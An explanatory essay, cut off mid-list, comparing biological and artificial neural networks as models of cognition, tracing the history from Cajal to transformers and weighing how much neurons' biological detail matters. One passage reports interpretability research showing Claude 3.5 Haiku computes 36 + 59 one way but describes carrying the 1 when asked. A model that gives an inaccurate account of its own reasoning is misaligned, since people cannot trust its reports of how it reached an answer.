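# Biological and artificial neural networks: do they share enough to be compared as models of cognition?

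## What is being compared?

A biological neural network is a group of living nerve cells, or neurons, that signal to one another across tiny junctions, the synapses. An artificial neural network is a mathematical system of connected units in which training sets the strength of every connection. Brains are biological neural networks. Artificial ones run as software, and they do the work inside image classifiers, translation programs and chatbots such as ChatGPT. The shared name is deliberate. The researchers who first wrote down an artificial network, in the 1940s, meant its units to stand for nerve cells, and the basic idea has stayed the same since, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

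Researchers disagree about whether an artificial neural network can serve as a useful model of cognition, that is, of how people perceive, learn, reason and use language. According to *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), the abilities of recent systems have revived a debate that goes back to the 1980s, when psychologists built "connectionist" models, networks of simple units that learned from examples.

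### A signal through one neuron

A neuron signals another by releasing a neurotransmitter into the synapse, a narrow gap between the two cells. The neurotransmitter molecules bind to receptors on the receiving cell, most of which sit on its branches, called dendrites. Binding opens channels in the cell's membrane. Charged atoms flow through and shift the voltage across the membrane slightly, up at an excitatory synapse and usually down at an inhibitory one.

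These shifts spread along the dendrites to the soma, or cell body, weakening as they go, and combine there with input from other branches. The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts below its surroundings. If the combined input raises the voltage past a threshold, typically about 15 millivolts above rest, sodium channels open rapidly near the start of the axon, the long fibre that carries the cell's output. This produces a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels the length of the axon. Spikes are all or nothing, so stronger input produces more of them per second rather than larger ones. At the end of the axon, each spike can trigger the release of neurotransmitter into synapses with other cells, where the process repeats.

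### The artificial unit

The artificial counterpart of all this fits on one line:

y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, one for each input, and b is the bias, a constant that shifts the total. To get w·x, multiply every input by its own weight and add up the results. The function f then turns the total into the unit's output, y. Take a unit with inputs 1, 0 and 1, weights 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.5:

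(0.6 × 1) + (−0.4 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) − 0.5 = 0.4

A common choice for f is the rectified linear function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so this unit outputs 0.4. If the inputs are instead 0, 1 and 1, the total drops to −0.6 and the output is 0.

The parts of the formula map easily onto the parts of the cell. The inputs are the activity of upstream cells, and the weights are the synapses, excitatory where positive and inhibitory where negative. The sum represents what happens at the soma, and the bias corresponds to the threshold. The output usually represents the neuron's firing rate, so a single spike has no counterpart. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists chemical exchanges, the many cell types and physical constraints among the things a weighted sum leaves out.

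Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later layer takes the outputs of an earlier one as its inputs, and the last layer produces the answer. A deep network has several layers between input and output. Without the function f, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six.

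Training starts with roughly random weights. The training algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from its target, and calculates, nearly always by backpropagation, which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It then updates the weights and repeats these steps many times.

Nobody knows exactly how many neurons the human brain has. The usual figure is 86 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Alain Goriely (2024) traced it to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71, and reconstructed the individual counts, which ranged from about 79 to 95 billion. With so few brains, his 95% confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he could find used the same counting technique on five women aged 71 to 84, and its data give an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation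 for the gap. The evidence supports only a rough range of 60 to 100 billion.

The human brain has far more synapses than the largest artificial networks have weights. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. This estimate comes from measuring synapse density under an electron microscope in the brains of five young men and multiplying by volume. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a similar figure for the neocortex, about 150 trillion, so the whole brain must have more. According to Griffiths and colleagues, the largest artificial networks have trillions of weights, which is tens of times fewer than the number of synapses in the neocortex. But this comparison treats one synapse as equivalent to one weight, which is disputed.

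### Three levels of analysis

Two things can be alike in one respect and unlike in another, and students of the mind have a standard way of keeping the respects apart. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that a full understanding of any information-processing machine takes explanations at three levels:

- **Computational:** what the system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute.
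- **Algorithmic:** how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and by what procedure it gets from one to the other.
- **Implementation:** what physical stuff carries out the procedure.

Marr's own example was a supermarket cash register. It computes addition because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr noted that these conditions are enough to define addition mathematically. The register's algorithm usually represents numbers as decimal digits, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a column exceeds 9. Its implementation is wires and transistors. A child doing the sum on paper may follow the same carrying procedure with a brain and a pencil, so the child and the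 register match at the first two levels and differ at the third.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, works out 36 + 59. The researchers found no carrying. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while a parallel path fixes its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Like the register, the model runs on transistors and can add, but it uses a different algorithm. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the 1, presumably because that is how people explain sums in the text it learned from. So neither a correct answer nor a fluent explanation is good evidence of how a system got the answer.

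Other language models may add differently again. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three mid-sized models add numbers up to 99. These models represent each number as a position on a straight line and on several circles, with a full turn for every 2, 5, 10 or 100. They add two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle of ten, 36 sits at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5, the last digit of 95. Erasing this structure from one of the models, GPT-J, harmed its addition about as much as erasing its whole internal state at that point, so the model relies on the structure to add. However, an earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues attributed arithmetic in language models to a collection of heuristics, and GPT-J gets only 80.5% of these sums right, so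 even "it computes addition" is only an approximate description of the model.

Marr thought mistakes could help reveal which algorithm a brain uses, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or given too little information. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain gets depth from two eyes, but experiments on human perception persuaded them that it was the wrong one. They kept their theory of what the visual system was computing and replaced only the algorithm.

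The top level, the problem a system learns to solve, is easier to identify in artificial networks because people write the training objective, whereas we have to infer the problems that shaped a brain. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use the training objective to predict errors. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, so they should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. GPT-4, released in 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. A person who can count to 30 can also count to 29, so here the difference between what the model and the person learned to do shows up in their behaviour.

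### What a model of cognition is for

How closely an artificial network needs to resemble a brain depends on what it is used for. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) separates tools from models. A tool is a means to an end, such as a program that speeds up the analysis of an experiment, and it need not resemble a brain. A model is a concrete instance of a theory, and scientists are interested in it for its own sake.

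One goal is to predict what a person will do, and what their brain activity will look like, when they are given a new picture or sentence. A network can do this very well using a method that no brain uses, just as Claude and the child both get 95 by different methods. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which introduces a contest to predict brain responses to films, concedes that better prediction does not by itself bring better understanding. Prediction is still useful, because poor predictions count against a theory. Ranking models by their predictions also draws attention to whatever the best ones have in common, which may be a clue to how the brain works. And once a model predicts well, researchers can easily try thousands of stimuli in simulation and test only the interesting results on a living brain.

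To explain cognition, a model must do more than predict behaviour. According to Griffiths and colleagues, a successful cognitive model should predict behaviour in fine detail, and its internal mechanisms should be serious hypotheses about human mental processes, which is a requirement at the algorithmic level. Suggesting experiments is the least demanding use, because if a hypothesis turns out to be false, only the effort of the experiment is lost. Networks can also show that something is possible. If a network learns grammar without built-in grammatical rules, then such rules are not strictly necessary for learning grammar, although people might still have them.

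### Where the two could share principles

There are five places to look for common ground, and evidence about one of them settles little about the others.

| Place | In a brain | In an artificial network | Level it mostly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single unit | A neuron turns synaptic input into spikes | A unit applies f to a weighted sum | Implementation |
| Wiring | Which cells connect to which | The arrangement of layers and connections | Implementation, with effects on the algorithm |
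| Learning rule | How experience changes synapses | How training changes weights | Algorithmic |
| Internal representation | Patterns of activity across many cells | Patterns of activity across many units | Algorithmic |
| Behaviour | What a person does, how fast, with what errors | What the network outputs, with what errors | Computational, with errors as clues to the algorithm |

Convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, show that a network can resemble the brain on one row of the table and not on another. Their designers based the wiring on the visual system, where successive stages pick out more and more complex features, but the usual training method has no known counterpart in living tissue. Research targets can also cover some rows and not others. Researchers in NeuroAI, the field that uses deep networks to model the brain, have proposed a "NeuroAI Turing Test", which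 *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes as a search for models that differ from a brain, in behaviour and in internal representations, no more than one individual differs from another. The test sets a very high standard for behaviour and internal representations but none for the other three rows.

Some researchers regard artificial networks as simplified but useful models of the brain. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, finds it remarkable that so few features borrowed from the brain, including learnable weights and many layers, are enough to imitate advanced parts of human cognition. Blake Richards argues in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that any intelligent system, natural or artificial, must obey certain general principles. Others regard the networks as engineering tools, despite their biological name. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Artificial Neural Networks with Keras* compares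 them to planes, which were inspired by birds but do not flap their wings, and the publisher Manning calls them mathematical constructs.

The remaining camp holds that the two are comparable only at some levels. The plane analogy suits this view rather well, since planes and birds obey the same aerodynamics with different parts. Rothschild (2026), a philosopher, takes this position in *The New Associationism*. He leaves aside whether brains contain anything like a deep network and suggests that both learn through gradual adjustment driven by error. This claim can hold even if biological and artificial neurons differ greatly. It also implies much less about how the brain carries out this learning, and Rothschild leaves it to psychology and neuroscience to find out whether humans learn this way.

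## How did the study of nerve cells lead to artificial neurons?

The artificial neuron developed over about seventy years, from the first clear pictures of nerve cells in the 1870s to a mathematical paper published in 1943. Its parts (a distinct unit, one-way connections, a sum and a threshold) came from different people working on different problems, few of whom were thinking about machines.

### Separate cells that add up their inputs

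In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi discovered a way to stain nerve tissue with silver. The stain blackens only a few cells in a slice, apparently at random, but it blackens them completely, so their branches stand out against a clear background. Golgi concluded from his slices that axons fuse into one continuous net. But the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal improved the stain and reported in 1888 that axons in the cerebellum of birds end freely, close against other cells. Cajal argued that the nervous system consists of separate cells, and that signals normally run one way through each, from the dendrites and soma to the axon.

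This view became the neuron doctrine. Golgi never accepted it, and he attacked it in his lecture when he and Cajal shared the Nobel Prize in 1906. Light microscopes could not show the gap between two cells, so the dispute lasted until electron microscopes revealed it in the 1950s. Channels join some neurons directly and let current pass between them, but most synapses in the mammalian brain have a gap. An artificial network follows Cajal's picture of distinct units with one-way connections, rather than a fused net.

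The English physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the word "synapse" in 1897, long before anyone could see one. He worked out its properties from reflexes. A reflex takes longer than the speed of conduction along nerves can explain, so something must delay the signal between cells. Several stimuli that are each too weak to cause a reflex can cause it together, and stimulating certain nerves suppresses it. In the artificial unit, these two findings became the sum and the negative weight. (Some encyclopedia entries describe Sherrington testing a theory of memory in 1898 by running currents down the spinal cords of rats. His 1898 paper actually maps which patches of skin each spinal nerve root serves, mainly in monkeys.)

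Ideas about learning were more speculative. In *Mind and Body* (1873), the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain proposed that every memory and habit has its own grouping of nerve cells, formed by growth at the junctions between them. The American psychologist William James went further in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He proposed that the activity at any point in the cortex is the sum of the tendencies of all other points to discharge into it, and that each tendency grows with how often and how intensely the two points have been active together. This is very nearly a weighted sum whose weights come from experience. But James was writing about "points" in the brain, not individual neurons, and neither he nor Bain had measurements to support their ideas.

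The threshold was on firmer ground. The French physiologist Louis Lapicque wanted to explain why a weak current has to flow for longer than a strong one to excite a frog's nerve. In 1907 he treated the membrane as a leaky capacitor, which charges up while current flows and loses charge all the time:

V(t) = R·I·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here I is the current, R is the resistance of the membrane and τ is the membrane's time constant. The nerve responds if the voltage V reaches a threshold. Since the voltage levels off at R·I, it never reaches the threshold if the current is too weak, however long the current flows. A pulse that lasts only as long as τ must be about 1.6 times as strong as the weakest current that works if it flows indefinitely. Later modellers added a spike and a reset to make the "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which neuroscientists still use. The artificial unit also has a threshold,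 but it doesn't model how the voltage changes over time.

Keith Lucas and Edgar Adrian in Cambridge showed that a nerve fibre's response is all or none. In 1926 Adrian and Yngve Zotterman recorded from single sensory fibres in a frog's muscle while they stretched it with weights. Heavier weights made the impulses more frequent but did not change their size. A modeller could therefore describe a neuron either as a unit with a varying firing rate or as an on-off switch, and the first artificial neurons were switches.

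### McCulloch and Pitts

Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, had sought since the 1920s the simplest possible mental event, which he called a "psychon". A psychon either happened or did not, and if it happened, its cause must have happened too. According to the historian Tara Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* (2002), he realised around 1929 that the all-or-none impulses of neurons could serve as psychons, but he lacked the mathematical logic to develop the idea. Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician still in his teens, supplied the logic after the two met in Chicago in the early 1940s.

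Pitts belonged to a group led by Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist turned mathematical biologist. Rashevsky defended idealised models of cells by pointing out that physicists get useful results from studying "ideal fluids", which do not exist. His group used differential equations to describe nerves as continuous processes. McCulloch and Pitts saw that if a neuron either fires or doesn't, its state is like that of a proposition, which is either true or false. They could then describe a network of neurons in the language of logic.

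Their 1943 paper starts from a short list of physical assumptions. McCulloch and Pitts, in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, assumed that:

1. A neuron's activity is all or none.
2. A fixed number of synapses must be active at nearly the same moment to make a neuron fire, and this number does not depend on earlier activity or on where the synapses sit.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
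4. An active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing altogether.
5. The structure of the network never changes.

Under these assumptions time moves in steps of one synaptic delay, and whether a neuron fires at one step depends only on which neurons fired earlier. In the paper's diagrams a neuron needs two active excitatory synapses to fire. The number of synapses from each input then determines the logical function:

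| Function | Synapses from A | Synapses from B | The neuron fires if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 2 excitatory | 2 excitatory | at least one input fired |
| A AND B | 1 excitatory | 1 excitatory | both inputs fired |
| A AND NOT B | 2 excitatory | 1 inhibitory | A fired and B did not |

A neuron in such a network can't fire unless something excites it, so NOT appears only in combination with other operations. A plain NOT would need an input that is always on. By chaining these small circuits, McCulloch and Pitts could build a network for any logical expression that is false when all its parts are false. They also remarked that a network with a tape and a means of reading it can compute exactly the same things as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract computer of 1936.

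One of their examples is an illusion in which a cold object can feel hot if it touches the skin briefly, but feels only cold if it stays there. They made a "cold" neuron that fires if the cold receptor was active for two steps in a row, and a "heat" neuron that fires if the heat receptor was active or if the cold receptor was active and then stopped. This network reproduces the illusion, but they noted that other networks would also do so under different assumptions about the receptors. They wrote that one cannot, in general, infer a unique network from behaviour. The cash register and the child present the same difficulty, because they get the same total by different means.

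McCulloch and Pitts believed much less of this about real neurons than their formalism suggests. They regarded learning as a lasting physical change, which their fifth assumption rules out, and temporary changes in a neuron's responsiveness as continuous changes in its threshold. They offered their networks as formal substitutes for networks that change in these ways, and added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Experiments had not yet shown whether inhibition blocks a neuron completely or only raises its threshold, so they assumed complete blocking and proved that a network built on either assumption can be replaced by one built on the other, although the timing may differ.

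McCulloch and Pitts were less cautious about the neuron's shape. They presented it as a basic assumption of neurophysiology that synapses always connect an axon to a soma. This left out the dendrites, which Cajal had identified as receivers half a century earlier. Their second assumption made the position of a synapse irrelevant, but their preferred explanation of inhibition was that inhibitory synapses sit where they can oppose the excitatory ones.

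The 1943 paper showed that cells with a few neuron-like properties could in principle carry out logical reasoning. It contained no evidence that brains reason this way. Its theorems also fall well short of proving its conclusion that a full specification of the network would give psychology everything it could achieve.

### Hebb's rule

A McCulloch-Pitts network does only what its designer wires it to do. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed how connections might form by themselves: if cell A repeatedly takes part in firing cell B, some change in one or both cells makes A more effective at firing B. Modellers usually write this as

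Δw = η·x·y

where Δw is the change in the weight, x is the activity of A, y is the activity of B and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If both cells are active at strength 1 and η is 0.1, the weight grows by 0.1. If either is silent, nothing changes. The familiar slogan "cells that fire together wire together" is from the 1990s and loses a detail, since Hebb required A to help cause B's firing.

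James had already proposed a version of the basic idea, and McCulloch and Pitts had briefly considered connections that start to work once the two cells have been active at the same time. They then showed that a network with loops and fixed connections could do the same job. Hebb built a theory of perception and memory around the change in the synapse. He proposed that groups of cells that were often active together would become linked into "cell assemblies", and that the activity of an assembly would be an elementary idea.

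Hebb's rule needs only the activity of the two cells, which makes it attractive as a model of biology. But the formula above never lowers a weight when both activities are zero or positive, and it includes no measure of error to steer the network towards a correct answer.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a theory as biological as Hebb's and as exact as that of McCulloch and Pitts. He thought the logical networks were implausible as models of the brain, because many needed more neurons than an animal has and some would fail if a single connection were wrong. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he assumed instead that the most important networks are wired largely at random at birth and that experience then changes them. He also wanted to explain why damage to the cortex often seemed to weaken many memories slightly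 instead of erasing a few, as the psychologist Karl Lashley had reported. If each memory is spread over many connections, removing some of them weakens all the memories a little.

A simple perceptron has three sets of units. Sensory units form a "retina" and respond to light. Association units each receive excitatory and inhibitory connections from scattered points on the retina, and fire if the total reaches a threshold. Response units add up signals from the association units and produce the output. Only the connections to the response units change during learning, so "perceptron" now commonly means just that single trainable layer.

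In the 1958 paper, Rosenblatt compared several learning schemes in which active association units gain strength, much as in Hebb's theory. In one of them the cells compete for a limited supply of metabolic material, so active cells grow stronger at the expense of inactive ones. The rule now in textbooks is the error-correction procedure that Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, analysed in detail. The response unit outputs +1 if its total is positive and −1 if its total is negative. If the answer is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, every weight from an active association unit changes:

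new weight = old weight + r·x

where r is the correct answer, +1 or −1, and x is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

Suppose a perceptron has to answer +1 to a square and −1 to a circle. It has three association units with weights 1, −2 and 0. The square activates units 1 and 2, so the total is 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. Because the correct answer is +1, the learning rule adds 1 to the weights of units 1 and 2 and leaves unit 3 alone. The weights are now 2, −1 and 0, and the square gives 2 − 1 = 1, which is right. The circle activates units 2 and 3, so its total changes from −2 to −1. Its answer is still correct but by a smaller margin, because learning one pattern can disturb another that shares units with it.

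It matters that the rule stops changing the weights when the answer is right. Rosenblatt also considered a procedure that moves the weights toward the correct answer at every presentation, even when the perceptron is already right. Suppose two patterns with different correct answers share a unit, and one appears ten times as often as the other. The shared unit's weight then gains ten for every one it loses, and the perceptron eventually gets the rarer pattern wrong, even if it started with a perfect set of weights.

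Frank Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights classifies all the patterns correctly, the perceptron's error-correction procedure will find a correct set after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of presentation, as long as every pattern keeps recurring. For a given set of association units, however, there are many classifications for which no set of weights works, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made the single-layer perceptron's inability to compute XOR famous.

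### What the perceptron was meant to copy

In 1958 Rosenblatt wrote that the perceptron should illustrate basic properties of intelligent systems in general, without going into the often unknown details of particular organisms. By 1962 he felt he had to insist that "a perceptron is first and foremost a brain model", and that building devices for pattern recognition was not his main concern. He called the perceptron an extreme simplification that copied no actual nervous system in detail. He also warned that a real neuron is more complicated than his units and might do by itself what takes a network of them.

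Rosenblatt thought the perceptron could be tested as a theory of the brain. In 1958 he claimed that six physical quantities, such as the number of excitatory connections to each association unit, were enough to predict how a perceptron learns. In principle, one could measure these quantities in an animal without looking at its behaviour, so a wrong prediction would count against the theory. The paper did not test its predictions against measurements from an animal, and its experiments were simulations on an IBM 704 computer. He also noted that a perceptron could learn to name the colour of an object on the left, but that naming the object to the left of a square was generally too hard because it depends on a relation between two things.

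Newspapers described Rosenblatt's work differently. On 13 July 1958 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. An Oklahoma paper ran "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", which Rosenblatt quoted in 1962 when he compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

Rosenblatt (1958) made exaggerated claims himself. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, he announced a forthcoming machine that could perceive, recognise and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". According to the subtitle, it would respond "like the human mind". His scientific paper of the same year is a better guide to what he had built, and it supports neither claim. It did report that a perceptron whose weights decay could sort patterns into two dissimilar classes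 without being told the right answers, but that is far short of identifying its surroundings.

### From the cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

Researchers borrowed from biology a second time when they designed the wiring of artificial networks. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, bars and edges onto a screen. Cells they called "simple" responded to a bar or edge at one angle and in one exact place. "Complex" cells also preferred one angle, but the bar could be anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells that prefer the same angle at neighbouring positions. They inferred this from the cells' responses because they could not trace the connections, and later recordings showed that some complex cells also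 get input that bypasses the simple cells.

Rosenblatt mentioned these discoveries in a footnote in 1962, and his 1958 design already included an optional early layer whose units draw on clusters of neighbouring points. The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built the whole scheme into a network, the neocognitron (1980). It alternates layers of "S-cells", which detect a feature at a particular place, with layers of "C-cells", which respond if the feature appears anywhere nearby. Higher layers combine simple features into more complicated ones. The network learned to recognise a few digits from unlabelled examples. In each round, the S-cells that responded most strongly to a pattern strengthened their connections, and cells that detected the same feature elsewhere received the same change.

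A convolutional network works on the same plan. Suppose a detector with weights −1 and 1 slides along a row of six pixels, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which has an edge in the middle. The five outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the 1 marks the position of the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. A second unit that takes the largest of the five outputs gives 1 in both cases, so it detects the edge regardless of its exact position. The detector corresponds to simple cells and the second unit to complex cells.

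In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network of this kind by backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights, because detectors at different positions shared the same ones. Sharing weights greatly reduces the computer memory and training data needed. In a brain, neurons at different positions have their own synapses, and there is no known way for one to copy its synapses to another. The division into local detectors and position-tolerant units came from research on cats, but the exact sharing of weights was an engineering choice. This is still the clearest case of a finding about the brain shaping a successful artificial network. It supports the view that deep networks are simplified models of vision, but only for their wiring.

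### Backpropagation and the turn to engineering

In a perceptron with one trainable layer, it is always clear which weights contributed to an error. This is harder to determine with several trainable layers, because the correct outputs of the middle units are not specified. Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a section on "back-propagating" error correction, but his threshold units made this difficult. If a unit's threshold is 0 and its total input rises from 0.4 to 0.5, its output is 1 both times, so the output doesn't show whether a small change in the weights was an improvement.

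Replacing the jump with a smooth curve solved this problem. With the common choice f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same rise in input changes the output from about 0.60 to 0.62, and researchers can use calculus to work out how each weight affects the final error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method for this calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos applied it to networks in 1982. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method, known as backpropagation, popular by showing that units in the middle layers learn useful features of their own.

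Modellers thus dropped the all-or-none response, which McCulloch and Pitts had used to link neurons to logic, for mathematical rather than biological reasons. They could still call the smooth output a firing rate, in line with Adrian's recordings. Rumelhart and his fellow psychologists presented their networks as models of thinking, which started a dispute over connectionism. In 1989 Francis Crick objected that brains were unlikely to learn by backpropagation.

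Engineers mostly based their design decisions on practical concerns rather than on the biology of nerve cells. For example, AlexNet, the convolutional network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012, used the rectified linear function because networks trained several times faster with it than with the smooth curves then in use. Its designers split the network across two graphics processors because it did not fit in the memory of one.

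Attention-based networks moved further away from nerve cells. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were working on translation programs that compressed each sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and translated long sentences poorly. They had the program calculate, for each word it produced, how much to draw on each word of the original. In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer almost entirely around this operation, called attention. Earlier language networks processed words one after another, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors. Most of today's large language models are transformers or close variants.

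In a simplified version of the operation, the network computes three lists of numbers for every word, called the "query", the "key" and the "value". To update the word "it" in a sentence, the network multiplies the query of "it" by the key of each word, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score for that word. If "cat" scores 2, "mat" scores 0 and the other words are ignored, a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of about 0.88 and 0.12, which add up to 1. The network then adds 88% of the value of "cat" to 12% of the value of "mat". The shares act like connection strengths, but the network recalculates them for every sentence, whereas the weights of a perceptron stay fixed once training ends.

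The word "attention" comes from psychology, but the operation was designed to solve a problem in machine translation. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) points out that writers still describe modern networks in biological terms, calling nodes neurons and connections synapses. In a transformer, those terms fit the ordinary layers between the attention steps, where each unit still applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

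## What do artificial neurons leave out, and when does it matter?

An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. It is the last in a series of approximations to a living neuron, and neuroscientists still use all the earlier ones, depending on the question they want to answer.

### From ion channels to a single number

In 1952 the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how the giant axon of the squid produces a spike. They described a patch of its membrane as an electrical circuit:

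C·dV/dt = I − g₁·m³·h·(V − E₁) − g₂·n⁴·(V − E₂) − g₃·(V − E₃)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the current the experimenter injects. The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the largest conductance of its kind of channel, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The numbers m, h and n lie between 0 and 1, track how far the channels' gates are open, and each have their own equation. If V rises, m rises quickly and lets sodium in, which raises V further and produces the spike's upstroke. Then h falls, which closes the sodium channels, while n rises and lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the gate equations to experiments that held the voltage fixed. The full set of equations then gave a spike of about the right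 shape that travelled at 18.8 metres a second, against a measured speed of 21.2.

Even these equations leave out a great deal. They average over individual channels, which open and close at random, and include only two types of voltage-gated channel, whereas a mammalian neuron has many. They also omit the chemistry by which a cell makes and adjusts its channels.

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, Lapicque's leaky membrane with a threshold and a reset, leaves out the ion channels. Its spikes are all identical, so only their times carry information. The plain version can't produce effects that depend on slower channels, such as bursts of spikes or firing that gradually slows under constant input. It is still good enough for many purposes. *Targeting operational regimes of interest in recurrent neural networks* uses it to simulate 4,000 neurons and calls it a useful description of cortical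 neurons in tissue and in living animals.

The next step replaces the spikes with a firing rate. Suppose the input is steady, and let D be the voltage above rest at which the membrane would settle if it never fired. After a reset, the voltage climbs along Lapicque's curve, D·(1 − e^(−t/τ)), and reaches the threshold θ after a time

T = τ·ln(D/(D − θ))

The neuron then can't fire for a short refractory period r, so its rate is 1/(T + r). Suppose the time constant τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, the neuron resets to rest after each spike, and r is 2 milliseconds. For a drive of 20 millivolts, T is 20 × ln(20/5), or about 27.7 milliseconds. Adding r gives one spike about every 29.7 milliseconds.

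| Steady drive (mV above rest) | Time to reach threshold (ms) | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | never | 0 |
| 20 | 27.7 | 34 |
| 30 | 13.9 | 63 |
| 40 | 9.4 | 88 |

The firing rate is zero up to the threshold and then rises almost linearly, much like the rectified linear function. The resemblance is weaker at low and high rates. The firing rate rises very steeply at first, reaching about 17 spikes a second at a drive of 16 millivolts, and the refractory period caps it at 500 spikes a second, whereas the rectified linear function has no upper limit.

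A firing rate takes time to measure. A neuron that fires 34 times a second sends a spike about every 30 milliseconds, so a cell that has to react faster than that can't estimate the rate from a single sender and has to average over many senders with similar input. *Targeting operational regimes* relies on this kind of averaging when it maps the activity of its 4,000 spiking neurons onto a model with two rates, one for the excitatory cells and one for the inhibitory ones.

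The last step removes time from the model. A rate model can still respond gradually to a change in its inputs, but the output of f(w·x + b) depends only on the current inputs.

### The argument over simplification

Rashevsky defended idealised cells by comparing them to the ideal fluids of physics. The comparison also shows, perhaps without his intending it, that an idealisation can be harmless for one question and badly wrong for another. A fluid without viscosity is a good model of ocean waves, but the same model wrongly predicts no drag on a ball moving steadily through the fluid.

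Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that few biological details affect which algorithm the brain uses. They separate details that constrain the possible algorithms from details that only serve whatever algorithm is running. The exact treatment of a computer's silicon is vital, but it doesn't restrict which programs can run, whereas the amount of memory does. They guess that ion channels, spikes, dendrites and signalling inside the cell usually play a lesser role. They think the important details are that firing rates can't be negative and that spikes, strong synapses and long axons use energy or take up space.

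Whittington and Dorrell illustrate this with two neurons that have to represent two independent quantities. Without further constraints, each neuron could carry any mixture of the two. If firing rates can't be negative and activity uses energy, the most efficient arrangement usually gives each neuron one quantity, which may be why many neurons in the brain have recognisable specialities. An artificial network can have both constraints, since the outputs of rectified linear units are never negative and designers can add a penalty for activity. Whittington and Dorrell concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", particularly for vision, where nobody knows the brain's algorithm.

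According to a conference abstract by Hilgert (2026), *Ion Channel Degeneracy and Neuronal Morphology Enhance Excitability Robustness*, point neurons (models without spatial extent) can reproduce varied behaviour with only a few channel types. In the fly's flight motoneurons, additional channel types and the cell's shape make firing more robust. A modeller studying what the neuron computes might leave out these details, but one studying why it keeps working when conditions change can't.

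Fitch (2023) argues in *Cellular computation and cognition* that each neuron is a computer in its own right, which processes information in its branches and its genes as well as at its synapses. If he is right, a model that represents each neuron as a single unit leaves out the computation that happens inside the cell.

These positions could both be right about different details, so each detail needs its own test. The natural one is to put the detail back and see whether anything changes:

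1. Decide what the model has to explain, such as a behaviour or the responses of certain cells.
2. Build one version with the detail and one without, of comparable size, and tune both equally hard. Keep every quantity that experimenters have measured near its measured value.
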